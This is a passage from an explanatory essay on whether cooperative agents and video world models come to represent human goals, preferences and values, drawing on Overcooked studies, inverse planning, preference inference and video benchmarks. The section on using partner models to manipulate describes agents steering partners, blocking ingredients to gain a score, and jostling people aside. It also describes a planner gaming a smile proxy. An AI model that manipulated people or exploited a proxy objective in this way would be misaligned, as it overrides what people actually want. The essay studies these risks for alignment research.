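Newer work varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also train their agent to predict what will happen next, using a loss of:

−log p(next state | memory of the game so far, agent's own action)

As with the household robot's world model, the prediction takes the agent's own action as given, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about what the partner will do. Zhang and colleagues could use the agent's internal state to predict an artificial partner's movements at well above chance and to infer how skilled the partner was. Agents trained without the prediction loss worked less well with unfamiliar partners.

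In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored higher than agents trained with five earlier methods. It had never trained in those kitchens, while four of the five others had. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), however, agents generally scored lower with 40 human partners than with artificial ones. The researchers attributed this to differences in how much Overcooked the people had played.

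### A fast cook who hates onions

These agents represent how able a partner is and what it will do next, because their reward depends on both. None of the experiments shows that an agent represents what its partner would endorse. Suppose the partner is a woman who prepares onions quickly but hates the job and would rather serve. An agent like Mon-Williams and colleagues' would learn how fast she does each task and keep her on onions for the whole shift. As with the distressed woman at the table, her dislike would matter only if it affected the reward, for example by slowing her down.

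*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studied language-model agents working together on physical tasks. Their coordination improved mainly because they reacted to shared information about what their partner was doing, and explicitly predicting the partner didn't reliably improve it further. According to the paper, neither better coordination nor accurate prediction proves that an agent attributes mental states to its partner.

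In some versions of Overcooked, a partner's preferences do affect the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup, and a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this and added onions to the same pot, producing mixed soup that nobody had ordered. An agent that practised with partners of different tastes would have a reason to detect what each one preferred. But if mixed soup earned as many points as any other, the agent could ignore those preferences again.

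An agent has a direct reason to learn what its partner wants only if its reward depends on whether the partner gets it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a setup in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer the reward from what the person does. In Overcooked, a robot that inferred it well would let the fast cook serve.

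Even this would teach an agent to understand only the kinds of values it met in training. An agent trained with a thousand partners who differed only in their tastes in vegetables might still be poorly prepared for their other wishes. The training partners would need to care about many different things, and the tests would have to include things that none of them had cared about. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method falls well short of this. It assumes a known and fixed reward, and they say it can't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will fit its partners' preferences or welfare.

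### Using a partner model to manipulate

In the two-job example, an agent rewarded for delivering as little soup as possible would need to know its partner's speeds just as much as a helpful agent would. It would use that knowledge to make the partner serve, at a rate of one soup every 54 steps. Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy, already used its model of human play to beat the people it modelled.

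Mon-Williams and colleagues found the clearest partner models in agents that could tell their partner what to do, which links modeling a partner closely to influencing one. The partner in that experiment always complied. With a person who could refuse, an agent would also gain from learning which requests she goes along with. Steering teammates is already a research goal. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) presents influence-based team steering, a method meant to improve cooperation in Overcooked teams of two or three.

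Some kinds of influence don't require a partner model. The self-play agents in the ring-shaped kitchen got people to move aside by continuing to walk into them. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) describes a way to train agents to reveal or conceal their goals without an explicit model of the other agent. So an agent without a partner model isn't necessarily safe in this respect, though a good model would let the agent tailor its methods to the person.

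Rewarding an agent for giving people what they want doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because designers have to choose a way to measure what people want. Suppose they count how often a person ends up with the soup she chose. If she wants tomato soup, the agent could raise that number by fetching tomatoes for her. It could also block the tomatoes until she gave up and chose onion soup, which would score higher if the onions were closer to the pot.

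## Does predicting scenes with people in them force a model to represent human goals?

The agents in the cooking experiments learned about their partners because their reward depended on them. A world model trained on video has no reward, but it still has to predict what the people on screen will do next. One argument holds that this alone would teach it what they are trying to achieve:

1. In footage of everyday life, people's movements are a large part of what varies, and so of what a model has to predict.
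2. The shortest explanation of those movements is usually that the people have goals.
3. A good enough predictor finds short explanations.
4. A good enough predictor of such footage will therefore represent people's goals.

If the argument works, designers get goal attribution for free whenever they make a video model accurate enough.

### A man crossing a station hall

Short explanations matter because predicting well and compressing well are equivalent. A model's log loss on footage, measured in bits, is the length of the message needed to encode that footage for someone who already has the model.

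Suppose a camera films a man from above as he crosses a station hall with eight exits. At each of 20 pillars, he can go left, straight on or right. The table compares three models of his path. The first assigns each option a probability of one third. The second predicts that he will keep walking in the same direction, and is right 80% of the time. The third represents how people walk to each exit, and is right 90% of the time given the exit he wants. It has to infer that exit as he walks, which adds at most 3 bits (log₂ 8) to its total prediction loss.

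| What the model relies on | Bits per pillar | Bits for the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 31.7 |
| His current direction | 0.92 | 18.4 |
| His exit | 0.57 | at most 14.4 |

Representing goals is more useful to a model when the footage is more varied. If people enter through 50 doors and leave through eight exits, there are 400 routes, and many more once crowds and cleaning carts get in the way. A model could memorise them all, but storing the eight exits and one rule for walking to an exit takes much less space.

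The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do that. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They wouldn't need the idea that she wanted to buy shares, but Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern. A video model can't track every molecule, so it has to find some simpler pattern, and people's goals are one possibility.

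Goals help a model predict behaviour only if they take fewer bits to describe than the behaviour itself. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function, namely one that awards a point at every step for doing whatever the agent does. Stating that "goal" for the man in the station would take as many bits as recording his path.

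In 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the intentional stance into a calculation called inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and works out the movements. An observer can run this backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose 20% of people in the hall are going to the flower stall and the rest to the stairs. At one pillar, 90% of people going to the stall turn towards it, but only 10% of those going to the stairs do. When the man makes that turn, the probability that he wants flowers rises from 20% to 69%. If he makes a second turn with the same percentages, it rises to 95%.

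*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to animations in which two simple shapes chase, help or obstruct each other and push objects around. Its program, SIMPLE, guesses the shapes' goals, strengths and attitudes to each other. It then simulates what would follow, using a planner and a physics engine, and gives the guess less weight the further the simulated positions are from those in the animation. Next, it revises the guess using a stretch of the animation that the simulation matched poorly. There were 36 possible goals, and people identified the right one 78% of the time. SIMPLE's accuracy didn't differ significantly from theirs in three of the four types of scene.

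This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for animations whose makers had given the shapes goals. It is weaker evidence for the third, because the researchers built the planner, the physics and the list of goals into SIMPLE. A network trained only to predict the next frame would have to learn all of these itself.

### Momentum, habit and limited capacity

In the station, assuming that the man will keep going the same way saves 13 bits, and knowing his exit saves only about 4 more. The same assumption works even better over very short intervals. At 24 frames per second, a man walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 6 centimetres between frames. If he starts slowing at 1 metre per second squared to look at the departures board, a model that assumes constant speed will misplace him by less than a millimetre in the next frame. After five seconds, it could be wrong by several metres.

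It would be a mistake to conclude that a model trained to predict one frame at a time never needs goals. When a model is trained on log loss and can remember the whole clip, its losses on the single frames add up to its loss on the entire path:

−log p(path) = Σ −log p(next step | all earlier steps)

A model can therefore still save the 4 bits, mostly at the few pillars where the man turns. But it can't if its memory lasts only half a second, because it will have lost the earlier turns that showed where he was going. Predicting his turns also competes for the model's capacity with predicting rain on the windows, a flickering sign and every other change in the picture, which weakens the first premise.

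A model can also predict people from their habits rather than their goals, as with the cook whose crêpe-making it could predict from a script. A model that has memorised the man's usual route does at least as well as one that represents the exit he is heading for, unless something disrupts his routine, such as a closed passage. If such disruptions are rare in the training data, representing the goal does little to improve a model's predictions.

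Ying and colleagues found a clear case of a shortcut failing. They trained a neural network called SocialGNN to label the animations from the way the shapes moved. When two shapes pulled the same object towards different places, it never classified their relationship correctly, while SIMPLE did so 91% of the time. Two shapes fighting over an object move along with it much as two shapes carrying it do, so the network often mistook the struggle for cooperation. SocialGNN learned from labels instead of predicting frames. Training on frame prediction would reward a model at least somewhat for telling the two apart, because a tug-of-war continues differently from a joint effort. How much it would do so depends on how many tugs-of-war the data contains.

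A JEPA can also leave people's choices out of its representation, in which case the argument doesn't apply. Limited capacity favours representing goals over memorising long lists of routes, because goals take less space. But when there is too little room for everything, a model does best to keep what saves the most bits across all its footage, so it will represent the exits that thousands of people use before it represents an old man who comes every Thursday to feed the pigeons.

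Prediction favors representing a goal only if doing so improves accuracy. Suppose the man wants the third exit because his daughter is in a school play at six. Once the model represents which exit he wants, representing the daughter adds almost nothing to its predictions about the hall. It would help the model predict footage that followed him all evening. The argument makes it plausible that models with long memories and varied data will represent many of people's immediate aims, but it doesn't show that every accurate predictor must. It gives less support for the claim that models will represent the reasons behind those aims.

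### What a general agent has to model

A proof from Google DeepMind looks like a firmer guarantee. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. Somebody gives the agent goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It is then possible to recover from the agent's choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most:

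√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it picks. Suppose a robot serves tea to a guest who accepts 80% of the time. It must achieve either "she accepts at most r of the next 20 offers" or "she accepts more than r", and its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks "more than r" when r is 15 or less and "at most r" when r is 16 or more. The switch at 16 out of 20 shows that her acceptance rate is about 0.8. With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the formula guarantees that the error is at most 0.06.

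Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

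A robot that could reliably steer a guest through long sequences of events would thus have to contain accurate information about how she responds. But the proof recovers each probability from goals that depend on it. If every goal the robot can achieve is about plates, the theorem implies only that it knows about plates. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it only has to get the right result from its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

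The theorem can also fail to cover rare events. If a biscuit makes one guest in a thousand ill, the same values of n and δ allow an error of almost 0.005, so the robot could treat the illness as impossible.

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) argues more optimistically that an agent in the real world will probably have to learn people's preferences to achieve its own goals, just as people have to understand one another's. It also claims that agents trained without at least simulated humans won't learn them. The first claim seems right for preferences that help or hinder the agent. Even for these, the theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because the model it recovers gives the probability that the guest will accept the tea but doesn't show whether she likes tea or is being polite.

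Cifuentes's extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe makes this clearer. If a goal refers to the true state of the world, such as "the guest is content", a nearly optimal agent must know the relevant probabilities even when it can't see whether she is content. He warns that this might no longer hold if the agent also had to act quickly. If the goal refers only to what the agent observes, such as "the guest is smiling", the agent needn't know whether she is content. In practice, training can reward an agent only for what a person or a sensor has registered, so the second kind of goal is much easier to train on.

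### The unbroken vase

People leave evidence of what they want even in scenes where they don't appear. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice walk through the room, but the vase is intact, and it probably wouldn't be if she didn't care about it.

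This evidence is stronger if the room has been busy. Suppose people who don't care about vases knock one over on 10% of their trips through a room like this, and people who do care on 1%. After 30 trips, the vase would still be standing 4% of the time if they didn't care and 74% of the time if they did. If the robot started with even odds, it should be 95% confident that Alice cares after 30 trips, but only 57% confident after three.

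Shah and colleagues' program does this for many possible preferences at once. It assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when a lot depends on it and acts almost at random when little does. It considers every path she could have taken to reach the present state, and looks for the reward weights θ that make this state most likely:

θ\* = argmax ln p(present state | θ)

The robot then combines these inferred weights with its instructions to decide how to act. In small grid worlds, it walked around the vase. It also learned that a toy train mattered but its position on the track didn't. A rival method that penalised any change to the room immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In another test, with no instructions, the robot began picking apples after finding two in a basket.

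The same reasoning applies to many other traces. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet, from which a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it. A video model would have many such examples, since somebody has arranged nearly every room in its training videos.

Some preferences leave no trace, however. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, it would have survived whether she cared about it or not, and the robot broke it. (If the robot didn't know where she had started, it spared the vase, because it also considered routes that led past the vase.) Shah and colleagues mention a more serious case. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't discover this preference.

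The assumed length of Alice's stay also affects what the program infers. If the program overestimates it, the intact vase becomes better evidence that she cares about vases, but two apples picked in 100 time steps suggest that she has little interest in apples.

Scenes contain a great deal of evidence about what people want, but a predictor doesn't necessarily use it. Shah and colleagues told their program how the rooms worked and which features to consider, including the number of broken vases, and designed it only to infer Alice's preferences. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of these aids with learned components and could reproduce a simulated skill from a single state, but its program was still built to infer what people wanted. A video model could predict an ordinary day in Alice's room from the fact that vases usually stay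 where they are. But if somebody moved the vase into her path, representing her concern for it would help the model predict that she would walk round it.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, Alice had put a battery into the toy train, so the train was running and there was one battery fewer. The program concluded both that she wanted the train to run and that she wanted to get rid of batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguished between the two goals.

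*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is much more general. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for every reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour.

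Suppose a man sets his alarm for six every night and then watches television until one. Each row of the table explains this perfectly.

| What he wants | How he plans | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep more than television | Badly, because he gives in to temptation | Switching the television off at eleven |
| Television more than sleep | Well | Leaving him alone |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular |
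| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly | Making sure he never changes |
| To avoid exactly what he does at each moment | He always picks what he likes least | Stopping him from doing any of it |

More accurate prediction wouldn't help choose between the rows, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict the person perfectly in every situation. Whatever a helper did, there would be some reward function under which it did at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

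Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three rows, which one would normally reject as contrived, are simpler than the first, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the last three rows adds only a line or two of code to that description. The first row has to specify how strongly each temptation affects him and when, and such biases can be oddly specific. In one experiment they cite, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so for every sensible explanation there is one of about the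 same length in which the person wants the opposite.

This is a problem for the compression argument, which relied on the search for short explanations leading a model to people's goals, but there is a partial answer. The proof compares ways of dividing behaviour into "wants" and "planning", and doesn't establish the internal structure of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The man's brain presumably does weigh sleep against television, and a short program that reproduced his choices in many situations might have to do something similar. A model could then contain the relevant structure, even though we couldn't tell from simplicity alone which part to call his values.

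Armstrong and Mindermann themselves answer that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Designers could build these assumptions in. One might be that if the man regrets every morning that he stayed up late, his regret is better evidence of what he wants than his watching television was.

Existing methods already contain rather crude assumptions of this sort. SIMPLE models the shapes as rational planners, and Shah and colleagues' program models Alice as making only random mistakes. A man who stays up late every night isn't making random mistakes, so a program with that assumption would infer that he prefers television. Language models can learn better assumptions from people's written judgments, but silent footage of the man on his sofa contains hardly any.

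Even the right assumptions would leave gaps, because people care about many things that their actions never reveal. An AI would have to predict those values from a limited sample, which de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a generative structure, which would let an AI infer some values from others. For example, if the man mostly wants sleep because he has to drive a school bus in the morning, one could guess that he would not want a sleeping pill that left him groggy.

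### The pointers problem

Even if a model represents what the man wants, designers who want an agent to act on those wants still have to find that representation among thousands of numbers and connect the objective to it. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it isn't clear what they should look for. People care about trees, friends and other people's happiness, which are all latent variables in their own models of the world: things they infer, sometimes wrongly, from what they see and hear.

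In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place. She ranks a world low when a picture includes a news report about mass graves, but she doesn't notice the killing when no picture shows any sign of it. The AI concludes that she objects to genocides that appear in the news. She actually cares about whether the people are alive, which appears in the data only through her imperfect impressions of it.

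An agent with a video-trained world model would face the same difficulty. Its latent state might contain one number that tracks whether a guest is smiling and another that tracks whether she is content. The two would match on most footage, so a designer who tested them on ordinary clips could easily connect the objective to the number for smiling by mistake. The planner would then look for the easiest way to produce smiles.

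Sometimes there may be no right number to find. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts that person's model of the world, it will plan around things that don't exist. If it uses its own, more accurate model, nothing in that model will correspond to what the person values.

Wentworth offers a partial answer himself. The concept of a tree describes a pattern found all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern, because it is useful for prediction. This idea grew into his research on natural abstractions, which he discusses in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). If very different minds tend to form the same concepts, then a model trained on video should have its own versions of many things people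 care about, and designers would mainly have to locate them. This is most plausible for concepts like "tree" and "person". It may also be true of immediate goals, because they explain so much movement. It is less plausible for dignity or fairness, which are hard to identify in footage.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching one model's concepts with another's. People have often discovered that something they valued isn't real, he argued, and an AI should learn how they would want to deal with such discoveries. For example, somebody who stops believing in ghosts may still want her grandmother's grave looked after. An agent that followed Demski's proposal would respect that wish, but it would already need to know a good deal about which changes of mind people endorse.

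## What have tests of video models found about human intentions?

Most video models can't answer questions, so researchers can't ask them what they predict a person will do. Some tests instead adapt a method psychologists use with babies, who can't answer questions either.

### Measuring surprise

In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains something impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen in both scenes but come out the other side in only one. If infants look longer at the scene where the ball doesn't come out, psychologists infer that they expected it to.

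For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used this method on V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA. They gave it the first part of a clip, let it predict the embeddings of the next frames, and measured how far these were from the embeddings of the frames that followed. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the comparison for a pair of clips as:

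surprise score = error on the impossible clip − error on the possible clip

"Surprise" here just means prediction error. The model gets a pair right if the score is positive, so random guessing would get half the pairs right.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, which uses computer-generated scenes, 66% in GRASP, and 62% in InfLevel, which uses real footage. It had not trained on any of these benchmarks. Untrained networks of the same design scored close to chance, as did a model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the length of the opening segment that gave each model its highest score on each physical property.

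V-JEPA was good at noticing when objects vanished or changed shape, but close to chance on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other. It also struggled when the right answer depended on an event shown earlier. Garrido and colleagues point out that it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. These weaknesses would matter more in footage of people, because people's goals show in how they handle objects and often in what they did a minute earlier.

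Later results on physics were much worse. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, was right 52% of the time. A smaller V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials got 54%, and one trained on recordings from cameras worn by three young children got 50%. People score 96%, according to the benchmark's makers.

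Either V-JEPA's grasp of physics doesn't extend to complicated scenes, or the surprise score is too crude to detect it there. Xu and Cai looked into the second possibility. The usual score averages the error over the whole picture, but the impossible event may occupy only a small part of it. Suppose a model divides the picture into 196 patches and a ball vanishes from four of them. In the impossible clip, the error is 0.1 higher in each of those four patches but 0.003 lower in each of the other 192. The decreases add up to about 0.58 and the increases to only 0.40, so the average error is lower for the impossible clip and the model gets the pair wrong.

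Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated a second, local score from those patches alone. They applied both scores to a small V-JEPA early in its training. The overall score was right on 66 of 150 pairs, but the local score was wrong on 19 of those. In 24 other pairs, only the local score was right. This model did badly on both measures, and a much larger V-JEPA did slightly better on the local score than the overall score for one type of violation (about 73% versus 68%). So the result doesn't overturn the 98%, but it shows that a correct overall score can come from elsewhere in the picture.

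In one of their examples, three of the four models had a larger error for the possible clip than for the impossible one, even at the spot where the violation happened. Xu and Cai suggest, but did not test, that this was because a moving object is harder to predict than the empty space it leaves when it disappears. Footage of people would have the same problem. If a man fills the sink and then walks out of the kitchen instead of washing up, he has done something unexpected, but the empty kitchen is very easy to predict.

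### Shapes with favourite objects

Psychologists have used looking times to study infants' understanding of goals as well as physics. In a 1998 experiment, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the original toy. They seemed to have learned which toy the person wanted, not just which way the hand moved.

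In 2021, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues turned experiments like this into the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. In one task, a shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, which then appear in new places. A model that has learned the shape's preference should have a larger error when the shape goes to the other object. Other tasks test whether a model predicts that a shape will take an efficient route, or remove a barrier blocking its goal. One of the networks Gandhi and colleagues tested was trained to predict video frames. It did no better than chance at predicting which object a shape would choose, though it did well on some of the tests of efficient movement.

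The AGENT benchmark, which Tianmin Shu and colleagues published the same year, uses three-dimensional animations. In some of them, a figure shows that it prefers one object to another by overcoming a harder obstacle to reach it. A neural network based on ToMnet, the network that learned to predict other agents in mazes, handled scenes like those it was trained on but generalised poorly to other types. A program with a built-in planner and physics engine generalised better.

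In 2022, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solved most of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's tasks almost perfectly with a program that infers goals by Bayes' rule, much like the inverse planners described earlier. A year later, Gala Stojnić and colleagues showed the benchmark's animations to 11-month-old infants, who expected the shapes to pursue objects instead of places and to move efficiently. The neural networks in the same study didn't match what the infants knew. These networks were small and had learned only from animations of shapes, so their failure is weak evidence about a model trained on a million hours of video of people. Nobody seems to have published results for V-JEPA, Dreamer or Genie on either benchmark.

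### Giving a video generator a belief

More recent tests use video generators, which turn a text prompt, sometimes with a still image, into a short clip. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven generators an image and a description of what somebody in it perceives, believes or wants. The description leaves out what the person does. In a typical case, a man believes that an object is in a certain box, but the box is empty. The generator should still show him opening that box.

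The 744 prompts pair each of 372 images with two different states of mind that should lead to different actions. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each video showed the right action. On a sample of 100 videos, its judgments matched those of the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time. The table shows five of the eleven generators.

| Generator | Visual quality (out of 5) | Right action for the state of mind |
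|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 59.5% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 47.2% |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 39.0% |
| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 22.2% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 11.9% |

Veo 3.1's videos showed the right action most often, although they were among the least polished. Some of the best-looking videos came from generators whose videos showed the right action less than a quarter of the time. A generator can evidently produce realistic footage without accurately predicting what people would do. The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The person in a video can also do something irrelevant or nothing at all, so a low score doesn't mean that the person usually took the wrong action. Li and colleagues also give no score for people doing the same task.

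They call one frequent mistake "omniscient bias". The generator shows a person acting on what is true instead of on what the person believes, so the man goes straight to the object he couldn't have known about. One would expect this from training on ordinary footage, where people are usually right about where things are and a model rarely benefits from distinguishing belief from fact. But this bias can't explain all the errors, because Veo 3.1 was right on 58.3% of the prompts about beliefs and only slightly more, 61.6%, of those about desires, where a false belief is not usually the difficulty.

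*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned classic psychology experiments into prompts that describe only what a camera could see. In one, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table but can't get to it while a boy watches nearby. The prompt doesn't mention what the boy does next, and the test is whether the generated video shows him helping. The paper tested eight video generators on 135 prompts covering 15 such situations. Sora 2 Pro scored highest overall at 79.6%, followed by Veo 3.1 at 72.4%, and the lowest score was 27.6%.

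These scores may overstate how well the generators understand social situations. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each video, and the score is the average of its answers. Only some of the questions concern the social situation. Others cover whether the video followed the prompt and looked plausible, so a video can earn points even if nobody in it behaves sensibly. Ten people who rated a sample with the same questions were more lenient than the model about appearance and stricter about social logic.

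Results also varied a lot between situations. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100% when somebody was in distress and another person might show concern, but scored 62.2% and 48.9%, respectively, when somebody needed practical help, as with the pen. Comforting may simply be more familiar, since films often show people hugging a crying child. The main test leaves out false beliefs because Peng and colleagues considered those experiments too long for five- to ten-second clips.

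SVBench comes closest to testing knowledge of what people find acceptable, because some of its prompts involve queues and personal space. Sora 2 Pro scored 82.5% on queues, while Wan 2.2, one of the better open models overall, scored 20%. But a model can score well on queues without representing that the people waiting would mind if someone pushed in.

### Inferring an outcome and drawing it

When a video generator shows the wrong action, it may have failed to predict what the person would do or failed to draw it. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate these two failures, although it tests physics. It uses pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. In one pair, the first image shows a box just far enough onto a table to stay there, and the second shows it sticking out a few millimetres further, so that it will fall. A generator solves a pair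 only if both of its videos show the right outcome, so choosing each outcome by coin flip would solve 25% of pairs.

The best of eleven generators solved 18.3% of the pairs. The generators did worse than coin-flipping mainly because they tended to show the same outcome for both images, which guarantees one mistake. Unclear videos also counted as wrong. The images did contain the necessary information, since the language model Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best generator. In a further test, Luo and colleagues moved objects in equal steps, only one of which changed the outcome. The generators changed their predictions about as often on the other steps as on that one.

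Luo and colleagues then added the correct outcome to each prompt. The best generator's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it could usually depict the right outcome when it didn't have to infer it. The same check would help explain mistakes on MindWorldBench. If a generator produces a convincing video when prompted with "he opens the left-hand box", its earlier mistake wasn't due to trouble drawing hands and lids.

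Even then, the generator might represent the man's belief without using it. One layer can encode where he thinks the object is, while the layers that draw the video follow the object visible in the image. The test would show that the belief didn't affect the output, which matters a lot to anyone planning to use the model as a simulator, but it wouldn't show that the information was missing.

Success is also hard to interpret, because these generators don't learn from pictures alone. Each has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers and is often a language model or a similar model. When a prompt describes a thirsty woman who thinks the jug is empty, the text encoder may already associate her state of mind with going to the tap. The generator would then only have to illustrate a conclusion that came from text. MindWorldBench also starts from a description of the state of mind, so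 the generator never has to infer a belief or desire from somebody's behaviour, whereas a robot at the breakfast table would have to.

The results therefore don't directly apply to the agents LeCun proposes. A video generator's success may depend on help from language that a purely visual model wouldn't have, and it may fail because it has to generate every pixel, which a JEPA doesn't do. None of the three tests, MindWorldBench, SVBench and the Flip Test, included a JEPA.

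### What people with cameras on their heads were trying to do

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, gives some idea of how well models with language can understand human intentions. The researchers used videos of everyday activities from head-mounted cameras. They stopped each video at a certain moment and asked multiple-choice questions about the wearer's goal, the wearer's beliefs and what the wearer would do next. For someone sewing, the goal might be to sew a piece of cloth, the belief that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye, and the next actions to pick up scissors, trim the thread and pass it through.

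| Question | Options | People | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 3 | close to 90% | over 80% |
| Belief | 4 | 70% | about 50% |
| Next actions | 4 | 77% | about 50% |

The models came close to people on goals but fell well short on beliefs and next actions. Part of the difference comes from how Li and colleagues wrote the wrong answers. For beliefs and next actions, every wrong option fits the wearer's real goal, so knowing that someone is sewing doesn't help the model choose between them. It has to notice what happened to the thread. A model could also answer many of the goal questions just by recognising the activity.

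The human figures come from only four people, who watched the videos at one and a half times normal speed. The language model GPT-4-Turbo inferred the beliefs counted as correct from written descriptions of what the wearer did afterwards, and people then checked them. The models tested, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1, are old, so current ones may do considerably better.

Some models received written descriptions of the actions instead of video, including the best performers on beliefs and next actions. Adding more of the earlier descriptions generally improved their answers, while models that watched video benefited much less from a longer stretch of it. Li and colleagues think this was partly because the video models always received the same number of frames, so the frames from a longer stretch were further apart. But when models had only the last moment to go on, a few frames were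 more useful than a few lines of text, because the text could leave out a simple action such as a hand reaching for the scissors.

Training on language doesn't fully solve this problem either. Ying and colleagues also showed their animations of chasing and helping shapes to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from large amounts of text and images. It was less accurate than people at identifying the shapes' goals.

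### Missing tests of human preferences

No published test seems to have examined whether a world model trained only on video represents what people prefer. The closest is the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's test of a frame predictor, but the preferences in it belonged to cartoon shapes. The published violation-of-expectation tests of V-JEPA are about physics. In the EgoToM paper, Li and colleagues propose future research on how far an understanding of minds can come from predicting actions alone.

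A violation-of-expectation test of goals would be fairly easy to make. The man with the kettle reached past a full cup to pick up an empty one. Researchers could film him taking each cup and check whether V-JEPA's prediction error is larger when he takes the full one. They would have to film both versions with the cups in both positions, so that the length of the reach didn't determine the result. They would also need situations unlike those in the training data, because a model trained on thousands of videos of people pouring drinks could pass just by having learned the usual sequence of actions.

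However, such a test couldn't measure whether a model understands values, because whether people expect an event doesn't determine whether they like it. Most people welcome a surprise party, and a neighbour's early-morning drilling may be just as annoying once it has become predictable.

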